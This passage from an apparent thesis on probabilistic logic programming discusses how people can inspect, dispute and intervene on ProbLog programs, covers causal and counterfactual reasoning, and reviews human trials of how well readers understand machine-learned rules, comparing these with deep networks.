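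Gentili also describes an industrial project in which a company supplies data, LIFTCOVER+ learns from it, and the company's operators use the predictions. The thesis instead uses conventional machine learning to predict which psychiatric patients are likely to stop taking their medication.

### Compared with general-purpose AI

AnyBURL, SLIPCOVER, NET-VISA and StaR Maps each answer questions about one domain, using relations that someone chose in advance. Large neural models can be used for questions about almost anything, so accuracy on a shared benchmark measures only part of the difference between them and these four systems.

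Russell and Delcker report in *Turing Lecture* that Russell expected most AI systems of the time to "hit a wall" and recommended probabilistic programming as a different approach. In *The Future of AI*, he lists what general-purpose AI still lacked, including real understanding of language and long-range thinking at several levels of abstraction.

Russell's assessment has held up poorly as a forecast about deep learning in general. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that require long chains of abstract reasoning, one of the abilities he had listed as missing. The best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and general-purpose models have since scored far higher.

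A high score in mathematics doesn't show that a model assigns sound probabilities to seismic events, and a language model comes with no proof that its probabilities are consistent. These are reasons to use probabilistic logic for particular tasks, but they don't show that general ability requires it.

Russell also predicted that "some kind of merger between probabilistic programming and deep learning" would drive the next phase of growth in AI. DeepProbLog, GRiD and language models that write WebPPL programs are mergers of this kind. So far, they have produced better tools for specific tasks, but there is little sign that general-purpose models depended on them to progress.

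## What a person can check in a program and not in a deep network

People who call a program readable may mean that they can dispute its rules, ask for the reasons behind an answer, change something and recompute, or predict the effect of an action. A model may support only some of these.

### Disputing a rule

An epidemiologist who has never heard of circuits or semirings can read the outbreak's transmission rule and object that it ignores vaccination. Suppose half the town is vaccinated, and the vaccine fully prevents infection through contacts. The correction takes one new fact and one new condition:

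```
0.5::vaccinated(X).
infected(X) :- contact(Y,X), transmits(Y,X), infected(Y),
               not vaccinated(X).
```

In the program for Ana and Ben, the correction lowers Ben's risk from 0.127 to 0.1135. Deleting the transmission rule lowers the risk to 0.1, so contact with Ana accounted for 0.027 of the original figure. Both results are exact, and the epidemiologist can compute them before deciding whether the correction matters.

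If a program never uses "not", adding a rule never lowers a probability and deleting one never raises it, so a person can quickly check any edit. Negation removes this guarantee. For example, if a rule says that uninfected people may visit the hospital, adding a new way to catch the disease makes visits less likely. Markov logic also lacks the guarantee, since a rule about cancer changed the probability of smoking.

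### Asking for the reasons

ProbLog can list the proofs of an answer. Carla's infection has two proofs. The more probable one, direct transmission from Ana, has probability 0.03 out of a total of 0.0363, so showing only this proof would be a fair summary.

Now suppose Ben has ten contacts, all known to be infected. His risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^10 = 0.975, but the most probable proof, which names one contact, has a probability of only 0.3. Each of the other nine contacts gives an equally probable proof, so the choice of contact is arbitrary. The proof is also a poor guide to reducing Ben's risk, because keeping him away from that one person would lower it only to 0.964.

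Kimmig and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They took three genes with known links to Alzheimer's disease and asked, for each pair, how likely it is that some path connects them in the Biomine network. The table shows the probability that at least one of the k most probable proofs holds:

| Proofs used (k) | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
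| 8 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Sampling put all three probabilities at practically 1. A biologist who saw only the best path for the second pair, which has a probability of 0.11, would think the connection doubtful, although it is almost certain under the program. For the first pair, even eight paths would give the wrong impression. Listing every path would not help, because even in an extract with only 144 links, the three queries had between 13,136 and 155,695 proofs each.

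An interface should therefore show how much of the query's total probability a proof covers. If the total is too hard to compute, the interface can show bounds instead, along with the reasons for and against the query that Renkens and colleagues use to derive them. It also helps to show how far the probability falls when one fact, such as Ben's contact above, is removed.

Ordinary proofs explain less when they depend on a "not". For example, a proof that Ben caught the infection from Ana includes the step "Ben is not vaccinated", which holds only because nothing proves that he is. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (Toni, Potyka and colleagues, 2023) treats such steps as assumptions that can be attacked. An argument is a derivation from assumptions, and it attacks another argument if its conclusion contradicts one of that argument's assumptions. An argument that Ben is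 vaccinated therefore attacks the argument that Ana infected him. In each possible world, one first accepts the arguments that have no attackers, then those that the accepted arguments defend against every attack, and so on.

Toni and colleagues prove that the probability of having an accepted argument for a query equals the query's probability in ProbLog. Adding up the probabilities of the separate arguments gives only an upper bound, such as 0.039 for Carla, because arguments overlap just as proofs do. With this result, a system could present an answer as a dialogue of objections and replies. They leave it to future work to build such explanations and find out whether these increase users' trust.

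A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. If a doctor accepts the transmission rule but thinks Ana was never exposed, the explanation should mention the exposure rather than repeat the rule. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, compute such explanations for knowledge bases with weighted formulas. Their system has an estimate of the listener's beliefs, which may be uncertain, and looks for statements that make the conclusion more probable for the listener while conflicting as little as possible with those beliefs.

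The method assumes that the system's model is correct. If the doctor is right and the travel record is wrong, a successful explanation replaces a true belief with a false one. Measuring how much an explanation raises the listener's confidence doesn't reveal this error, so anyone checking the program also needs to see the statements on which the two sides disagree.

### Observing and intervening

Learning that Ben is infected makes it more likely that Ana was exposed, since she may have infected him. If researchers deliberately infect Ben in a medical trial, his infection is not evidence that Ana was exposed, although he can still infect her.

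Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, compute the effect of an intervention by editing the program. To infect Ben, one deletes every rule that concludes infected(b) and adds infected(b) as a fact. To keep him healthy, one only deletes the rules. In the original program for Ana and Ben, this gives:

| Ben | Ana had an exposure | Ana is infected |
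|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.10 | 0.127 |
| We observe that he is infected | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| We infect him | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| We observe that he is healthy | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| We keep him healthy | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An official who planned from the observed figures would expect keeping Ben healthy to cut Ana's risk to 0.07, but the program computes 0.10. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, note that ProbLog has no built-in operator for interventions, so users can easily condition on a statement by mistake when they mean to intervene.

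Deleting rules in this way relies on reading each rule causally, so that its conditions bring about its conclusion, because the distribution semantics doesn't justify the deletion. Rückschloß and Weitkämper derive the causal reading from a few principles: effects follow whenever their causes are present, nothing happens without a cause, and every causal explanation must start from premises outside the model. The last principle rules out a world in which Ana and Ben are each other's only source of infection.

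Their theorem shows that rules about effects never change the probabilities of causes in a stratified program, so an intervention can change only what lies downstream of it. The theorem covers the outbreak program even though its infections can be mutual, whereas earlier work linking ProbLog to Judea Pearl's standard theory of causality covered only programs without cycles. The proof is for programs without variables, so one has to ground the rules first.

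Programs outside this class can give absurd predictions. In another version of Rückschloß and Weitkämper's doorbell example, Anna hears the bell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers if they hear it and the other doesn't answer. If both hear it, there are two stable models, and splitting the probability evenly between them gives Anna an overall probability of 5/12 of answering. If two children are at the door, they get a chocolate bar only from Anna, and exactly one of them eats it. When both adults hear the bell, there are now two stable models in which Anna answers and one in which Kilian does, so an even split raises Anna's overall probability of answering to 1/2. If one child decides not to eat any chocolate, it drops back to 5/12, as though that decision had influenced who came to the door.

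Rückschloß and Weitkämper's alternative semantics determines who answers before it determines who eats, so Anna's probability is 5/12 throughout. They prove that this semantics works for every program in their framework and agrees with the usual semantics on stratified programs.

These theorems guarantee that a program's predictions about interventions are coherent if its rules describe the real causes. If Ana and Ben both caught the virus from the town's water, keeping Ben healthy would not protect Ana, even if the program predicts that it would.

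### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions combine an observation with an intervention that contradicts it. For example, suppose Ben and Carla both fell ill in the program with Carla, where only Ana can have had an exposure. Would Carla have been infected if someone had kept Ben healthy?

The standard method updates the probabilistic facts to reflect what happened, deletes the rules for Ben's infection, and then computes Carla's risk. The probability that Ben and Carla are both infected is 0.0153, and the probability that they are both infected and Ana also transmits to Carla directly is 0.009. Carla's risk with Ben kept healthy is therefore 0.009/0.0153 = 0.59, so keeping him healthy would have prevented her infection with probability 0.41. Without the observation, her risk with Ben kept healthy is only 0.03.

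One can't get this answer by first editing the program and then conditioning on Ben's infection, because in the edited program he is never infected. Kiesel and colleagues instead make two copies of the rules, one for what happened and one for what would have happened:

```
infected(c)       :- transmits(b,c), infected(b).
would_infected(c) :- transmits(b,c), would_infected(b).
```

Both copies use the same probabilistic facts, so if Ben would have transmitted to Carla in one, he would in the other. A person conditions on the observations in the first copy and intervenes in the second. Any ordinary inference system can then compute the answer. In tests with a limit of 30 minutes per query, this worked for programs of moderate size if their structure wasn't too complicated.

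Kiesel and colleagues prove that the answers agree with Pearl's theory if the program's rules, read as equations, have exactly one solution for every choice of facts and every intervention. Programs without cycles always meet this condition. The program for Ana and Ben fails this condition because, if neither was exposed and each would transmit to the other, the equations have two solutions, one in which both are infected and one in which neither is. The procedure still produces a number for such programs, but Kiesel and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret it.

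Counterfactuals also need more knowledge than interventions do. Take two programs about a treatment, each with the fact `0.5::u`:

```
% Program 1
recovers :- u.

% Program 2
recovers :- treated, u.
recovers :- not treated, not u.
```

In both programs, the recovery rate is 50% with the treatment and 50% without it, so no randomised trial could tell the programs apart. But a patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it under Program 1, and would not have under Program 2. The difference depends on what the fact u does in the situation that never occurred, which nobody can observe.

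Habib and colleagues criticise the two-copy method for relying on untestable assumptions like these. Their alternative keeps one copy of the program and splits only the statement that the intervention changes. It removes the rules for Ben's infection and substitutes a fixed value wherever his infection was a condition of another rule. They report that inference took about 35% less time on synthetic programs. That figure needs independent confirmation, because their pseudocode for the two-copy method gives each copy its own random facts, although their text describes the facts as shared. A single copy also has only one version of Carla's infection, so a question that compares her actual illness with a hypothetical one still seems to need two.

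### Rules learned from correlations

A rule-learning algorithm that sees only records of what happened has no information about interventions. Suppose 20% of people are infected, half of the infected have a fever, and nobody else does. Two programs fit these records perfectly:

```
% Infection causes fever
0.2::infected.
0.5::fever :- infected.

% Fever causes infection
0.1::fever.
infected :- fever.
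0.111::infected :- not fever.
```

If everyone takes a drug that prevents fever, the infection rate stays at 0.2 under the first program but falls to 0.111 under the second. Both programs are short and readable, and they make identical predictions when nobody intervenes. Scoring them by likelihood therefore gives no basis for choosing the first, and a learned program isn't causal just because it is written as rules.

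Data can determine the direction of causation when the two directions would produce different patterns. Suppose Ana's and Ben's infections are independent, and each can cause Carla's. Once we know that Carla is infected, learning that Ana is healthy makes it more likely that Ben is infected. If Carla's infection were instead the cause of theirs, Ana's and Ben's infections would normally be related until we learned whether Carla was infected, and independent after that.

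Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, turn this idea into a test for learned programs. They draw an arrow from each random condition to its conclusion, then use known rules to find which arrows can't be reversed without changing which statements are independent. If none can be reversed, every program that meets their conditions and has the same distribution gives the same predictions about interventions.

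Relational rules can determine the direction of more causal arrows than independence alone can. In one example, a student's intelligence affects whether the student passes mathematics and English. With independence alone, one of the two arrows could be reversed. But if we assume that intelligence and passing are related in the same direction for every student and subject, both arrows have to be reversed together. The two results would then be independent causes of intelligence, which implies a different pattern of independence. So both arrows must run from intelligence to passing.

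The test requires that the program has no cycles and that every independence in the data comes from the arrangement of the arrows. Rules that hold without exception often violate the second condition, and Wurm and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are especially common in probabilistic logic programming. They therefore exclude rules with probability 1, except for those that define the background data. The outbreak program violates the first condition, because Ana's and Ben's infections can each cause the other. The test also compares only programs about the same statements, so it can't detect a common cause that nobody recorded.

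### Deep networks in 2026

Engineers can edit a neural network too, by changing any weight or internal signal and recomputing the output exactly. But they usually don't know what the changed number stands for, so they can't tell in advance which edit corresponds to "vaccinated people don't catch the disease".

Interpretability research tries to find out what activity inside a network represents, and has had some success. One line of research, which includes July 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues, finds readable representations inside networks. But a researcher's label for a pattern of activity, such as "infected", is a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher can alter the pattern and see whether the network's answers change as they should if the label is right. A label that passes on the tested inputs may still fail on others, and other parts of the network may carry the same information.

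Language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which can look like a proof. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) discusses the limits of relying on such text. The text is an output of the network, so if a model writes that contact with Ana raised Ben's risk, the contact may or may not have affected its estimate. A person can remove the contact from the question and ask again, but this tests the claim for only that question.

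With exact inference in ProbLog, the probability of a query depends only on its proofs and the probabilities of the facts in them. The complete set of proofs therefore fully shows how the program reached its answer, and a person doesn't need an experiment to establish that the program used them. This is an advantage over deep networks, but its practical value depends on whether a person can understand the proofs and whether the statements in them mean what they appear to mean.

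### Where inspection breaks down

The most obvious obstacle is size. AnyBURL learned six million rules for one knowledge graph, and reading them at ten seconds each would take more than eight years of full-time work, so nobody can audit the whole model. Individual answers are easier to check, because a single rule fully explains each score. A ProbLog program with the same rules would combine all the proofs of each answer, and would have the same problem as Biomine.

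Invented relations are harder to judge, even in short programs. One of Wurm and colleagues' examples, derived from the university data, includes these rules, where p and q stand for probabilities:

```
p::r11(A,B,C) :- publication(D,A,C), publication(D,B,C).
q::advisedby(A,B) :- r11(A,B,C), student(A), professor(B),
                     project(C,A), project(C,B).
```

The name r11 is meaningless, but its definition suggests that A and B share a publication. Assuming that all links between two relations point in the same direction, Wurm and colleagues find that the arrows from r11 to advisedby are determined, and conclude that the program can be used to reason about interventions. It seems more plausible that students publish with professors who already advise them. It is also unclear what action would make r11 true while leaving the publications unchanged. A reader can raise both objections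 only because this definition is one line long. Few readers would be able to raise them if r11 depended on r10, which depended on r9.

A reader can understand every formula in a Markov logic network and still not know what a weight of 1.5 does, because its effect depends on the other formulas. The probabilities in a logic program are easier to interpret, but when several learned rules cover the same cases, the data may determine only their combined effect. Changing a number and recomputing the answers is therefore safer than interpreting the number on its own.

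Compiled circuits are no more readable than neural networks, but the program's rules specify exactly which probabilities a circuit must give. A person can therefore check a circuit without reading it, by compiling the program with a second, independent system and comparing the answers, though they still have to trust the compilers.

A neural predicate has no such specification. In the program that reads chest scans, the proof that a meeting is risky ends with "Ana is infected, probability 0.9", and that number comes from a network. The user can still set Ana's status by hand and compute what follows. But to find out whether the network reads her scan correctly, the user has to test it like any other network, because the program can give correct answers even when the network has learned the wrong concepts.

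## Trials with human readers

Whether people can follow a program is a question about people, so only tests on people can answer it. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988 to judge learning systems partly by such tests. He set three criteria:

- A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
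- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the data.

Neural networks generally meet only the weak criterion. Rule learners such as SLIPCOVER also meet the strong one, which requires rules but no readers.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues write in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that nobody documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion for almost thirty years. They attribute this to the lack of a measurable definition of understanding, and they propose one modelled on school reading tests. They define a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the group's average accuracy in classifying new, randomly chosen cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again.

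Comprehensibility depends on the readers as well as the program, so nurses may not understand a program that is clear to programmers. It also covers only the ability to apply a rule correctly to new cases, and someone who can do that may still not notice that the rule is false.

### Reading programs about a family

Muggleton and colleagues first tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed at least one course in Prolog. Nine others started, but three didn't finish, and the researchers excluded six for answering "don't know" to more than half the questions. Excluding those six probably raised the average scores.

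Each student read four programs about a family tree. The programs defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but called each of these relations p. The one for "grandparent" has four rules. The first is

```
p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

and the others replace one or both occurrences of "father" with "mother".

Half of each student's programs used an extra relation, p1, which means "parent". The definition then needs only one rule about p,

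```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
```

and two about p1, which state that fathers and mothers are parents.

Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names. Others saw q1, q2 and two-letter codes.

For each program, the students answered seven questions and suggested a meaningful name for p. Five questions asked whether p holds for two given people, and two asked for whom it holds, with four possible answers. Someone who guessed every time and never chose "don't know" would get three right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers, with the number of students in brackets:

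| Program | Correct name for p | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

On every program, students who named it correctly did clearly better. This doesn't show that a name helps people understand a program, because understanding the program would also make it easier to name. Scores did not generally improve when the researchers asked for the name before the questions, so a correct name seems to be a sign of understanding rather than a cause.

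The "ancestor" program was the hardest, although it is short. The 78 students averaged 4.2 on "ancestor" and 6.2 on "great-grandparent", which takes eight rules without p1. "Ancestor" is recursive, like infection in the outbreak program. More than half the students failed to name it correctly, and those who gave a wrong name did no better than guessing. Fatigue may explain part of the difficulty, because every student read this program last.

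Students who saw the familiar words "father" and "mother" scored higher on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the words had no effect). The extra relation p1 didn't help in general. The strongest sign of a benefit came from "great-grandparent" with coded names, where p1 cuts eight rules to three. Students who answered the questions before naming the relation p scored about 1.6 points higher there with p1, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). A learner that invents relations makes its programs shorter, but these results give little reason to expect readers to find them easier to understand.

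### Using a rule that people could not find

The same researchers then tested the ultra-strong criterion itself, with 43 other Osnabrück students who also knew Prolog. They disguised the family tree as a chemistry problem. Two reactions, q1 and q2, turned some substances into others, and the students had to work out which pairs of substances were "exothermic". A pair was exothermic if two reactions in a row led from one substance to the other, which is the same rule as the one for "grandparent".

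Metagol, a system that learns logical rules from examples, found the four rules that define this relation. Of the 22 students who tried to find them from the same examples, 13 wrote something down and only one was right. The researchers left this student out of the scores, which are again out of seven:

| Group | After studying only the examples | After seeing the learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rules first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
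| Saw the rules straight away (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Practice can't explain all of it, because students who saw the rules straight away also did much better than those who had only the examples. The two scores after seeing the rules did not differ significantly. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

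However, the rise overstates how much the rules taught. Guessing would give a score of three, so the score of 1.76 before students saw the rules suggests that many of them chose "don't know". Some of the improvement may come from students becoming willing to answer. The scores with the rules are 2.2 and 1.3 points above the guessing score.

The experiment also had no group that received the same knowledge in another form. One English sentence about two reactions in a row might have worked as well as four lines of Prolog, or better. So the result shows that people can apply learned rules they couldn't have found themselves, but not that logic is the best way to present those rules.

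### Explanations that do harm

A learned rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference:

```
effect = accuracy after studying the explanation
         − accuracy after studying only the examples
```

An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

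The system MIPlain learned a winning strategy for noughts and crosses. In trials with university students, German schoolchildren and people recruited online, explanations of this strategy had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the researchers think the children had too much to take in.

They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying one of nine territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three that share a resource. The moves correspond exactly to those in noughts and crosses, but few people notice. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then faced rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were right, but only one group also saw explanations. These were texts and pictures the researchers derived from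 MIPlain's rules, so the participants never read a program.

Ninety people took part online. The main analysis covers the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, with 29 in each group:

| Position | Strategy in the explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Can win in one move | Complete a line | None observed |
| Can win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Beneficial (p = 0.028) |
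| Can win in three moves | Make one pair, so that any reply leads to a position that can be won in two moves | Harmful (p = 0.005) |

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free. Two pairs guarantee a win because the opponent can block only one of them.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by a "cognitive window" with two limits. First, people can search only a limited number of candidate strategies, so a rule set must be small. If a program has n rules, each with at most j conditions, and there are m templates for rules and p basic relations, the number of candidate programs is

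```
m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

In the game, m is 4, and p and j are 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of candidates by 32. There are about a thousand candidates with two rules, a million with four and 34 billion with seven, which is the length of the three-move strategy when written out in full. Second, applying a rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. With the two-move explanation, players don't have to work through every reply, but the one-move explanation is only an instruction to look for a winning move, which they would do anyway.

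The window fits the results, but this trial is weak evidence for it. The researchers estimated how many rules people can handle from what participants in the same trial wrote about their moves. They then used these limits, two rules for the online participants and four for students, to explain the same participants' scores. The trial used only three kinds of position, so other explanations would fit too. A parallel trial with students is too small to help, since its analysis compares seven people with two.

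The written answers suggest that people who could describe a strategy could also use it. Among online participants who had seen explanations, all eight good descriptions of a one-move win accompanied correct moves, compared with four of the 16 poor ones. These figures understate how well people played, because the researchers asked mainly about wrong or hesitant moves. Nobody described the three-move strategy well. Good descriptions of two-move wins were rare both with explanations (two of 37) and without them (one of 33), although the explanations had improved people's moves.

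### Teaching one relation before another

If size is the obstacle, it may help to teach a large program in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. The participants, recruited online, had no background in programming. Some learned to merge before they learned to sort, and others learned in the opposite order. Within each order, some also received explanations of merging derived from machine-learned rules, but nobody received explanations of sorting.

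The score compares a participant's order with the correct one and equals 1 if they match. For the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, it is 0.66, even though four of the six numbers are in the wrong place, because moving the 6 to the end would correct the whole order. The score is a better measure of sorting than the share of numbers in the correct position.

People who learned to merge first were better at sorting, and some rediscovered how to split a problem into smaller ones. Those who also saw the explanations adapted their strategies further and performed better. Ai and colleagues suggest that someone who already knows how to merge has a shorter definition of sorting left to find, and so has fewer candidates to search.

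How well readers understand a rule thus depends on what they learned before it. A learned program may be harder to follow when its rules are listed in order of score than when each relation is explained before the rules that use it.

### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts wrote templates to translate rules into ordinary language, which takes new work for every subject area. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models instead. A rule learner produced logic programs, two language models described what the code did, and another turned their descriptions into an explanation. Three language models then rated the results.

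The explanations were meant to teach people how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible locations of the fault in half. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven provides 0.54 bits. Participants trained on electrical circuits, then chose tests in circuits, in blocked water pipes, and in a search for a number in an ordered list. The score was the information their chosen test provided, scaled so that the best available test scored 1.

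The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six who took a very long time. Of the other 144, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. In the preregistered analysis, the groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water and 0.41 for lists).

This result is evidence against a large benefit from the explanations, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. A simple comparison of 40 people with 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

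The language models used as judges, however, rated the automatically written explanations above the experts' templates from the game and sorting studies, although those templates had helped people learn. For one part of the circuit task, they also gave high ratings to some explanations that were wrong because they ignored the circuit's structure. The researchers had to check the top quarter by hand before choosing which ones to show. The language models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may write better explanations, but a high rating from another language model would be poor evidence of that.

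The experts' explanations may have helped some participants. Among the 56 people who did well on their first test item, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than the self-taught group by about one standard deviation (p = 0.046), and better than the group given automatic explanations by nearly as much. These results are exploratory. The three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, and the researchers looked for effects in several subgroups, including fast readers, slow readers and difficult items, which makes chance findings more likely. Ai and colleagues suggest that short explanations of the main decision rule demand less of the reader, which is consistent with the cognitive window, but a new trial would have to confirm this.

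### Rules, tables and trees

Besides rules, readable formats for a model include decision trees, which set out a series of questions, and decision tables, which have a row or column for each combination of conditions. Huysmans and others found in 2011 that people answered questions about decision tables more accurately, quickly and confidently than questions about trees or rules, and preferred the tables. In another study that year, by Allahyari and Lavesson, people rated trees as more understandable than rules. *RuleMatrix* (2018) reports that researchers have reached no consensus about which format is best.

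Rules are also harder to read when they depend on one another. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so understanding the tenth rule requires reading the first nine. In a decision set, each rule can be understood on its own. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found in 2016 that people described a class three times as accurately from a decision set as from a decision list, in less time and with fewer words. A logic program without "not" resembles a decision set, since each rule gives a sufficient reason for its conclusion. Annotated disjunctions resemble a decision list once they are translated into sequential choices, so the original form is probably easier to read.

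Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested visual alternatives to a plain list of rules. Some design choices strongly affected how quickly people processed the rules but had little effect on accuracy. Better displays could therefore save an auditor time without preventing many mistakes.

### What nobody has tested

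The programs in the family, chemistry, game, sorting and circuit trials were all deterministic, so readers didn't have to combine probabilities, as they would with a probabilistic logic program. No published trial seems to have measured how well people understand probabilistic logic programs, though the search for one was limited. The closest work may be a study by Pigi Kouki and others of explanations from a recommender system built on probabilistic soft logic, but it examined which explanations users liked and found persuasive. Toni and colleagues propose to study trust, which is also a poor substitute for comprehension because people can trust an explanation that is wrong.

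Probabilities add difficulties that the trials could not detect. A reader of the outbreak program for Ana and Ben could follow both rules correctly and still get Ben's risk slightly wrong by adding the probabilities of overlapping proofs. A larger error is to confuse the probability that Ben is infected given that Ana had an exposure (0.37) with the probability that Ana had an exposure given that Ben is infected (0.29).

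Psychologists have studied this confusion for decades, mostly with medical tests. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that many more people solve such problems when they see counts instead of probabilities. In the outbreak example, out of 1,000 pairs like Ana and Ben, Ana has an exposure in 100, Ben is infected in 127, and both are true in 37. A system could easily add such counts to its answers, but it is unknown whether they would help readers of a program with many interacting rules.

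The choice of readers and programs also limits how far the results carry over. The students who read actual code knew Prolog, and their longest program had eight rules. An epidemiologist without that training might do worse on the same program, or better on one about diseases. The game and circuit trials used people without special training but gave them explanations in ordinary language, so they tested the translation as much as the rules. None of the trials came close to the thousands of rules that a knowledge-graph model can contain even after pruning.

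The tasks were also narrow. Participants classified cases, chose moves or tests, and sorted numbers, but nobody had to find a false rule, notice a missing cause or predict the effect of an intervention. Researchers could test these skills by planting an error in a program, such as a rule that fever causes infection, and counting how many readers find it.

None of these trials compared a program with a deep network either. They usually compared readers who were given an explanation with people who saw only examples, which shows whether an explanation is better than nothing. To test whether programs are easier to inspect than networks, researchers would have to give one group of readers a program and a similar group a network with the best available explanations. Both models would have to predict about equally well, and both groups would have to answer the same questions.
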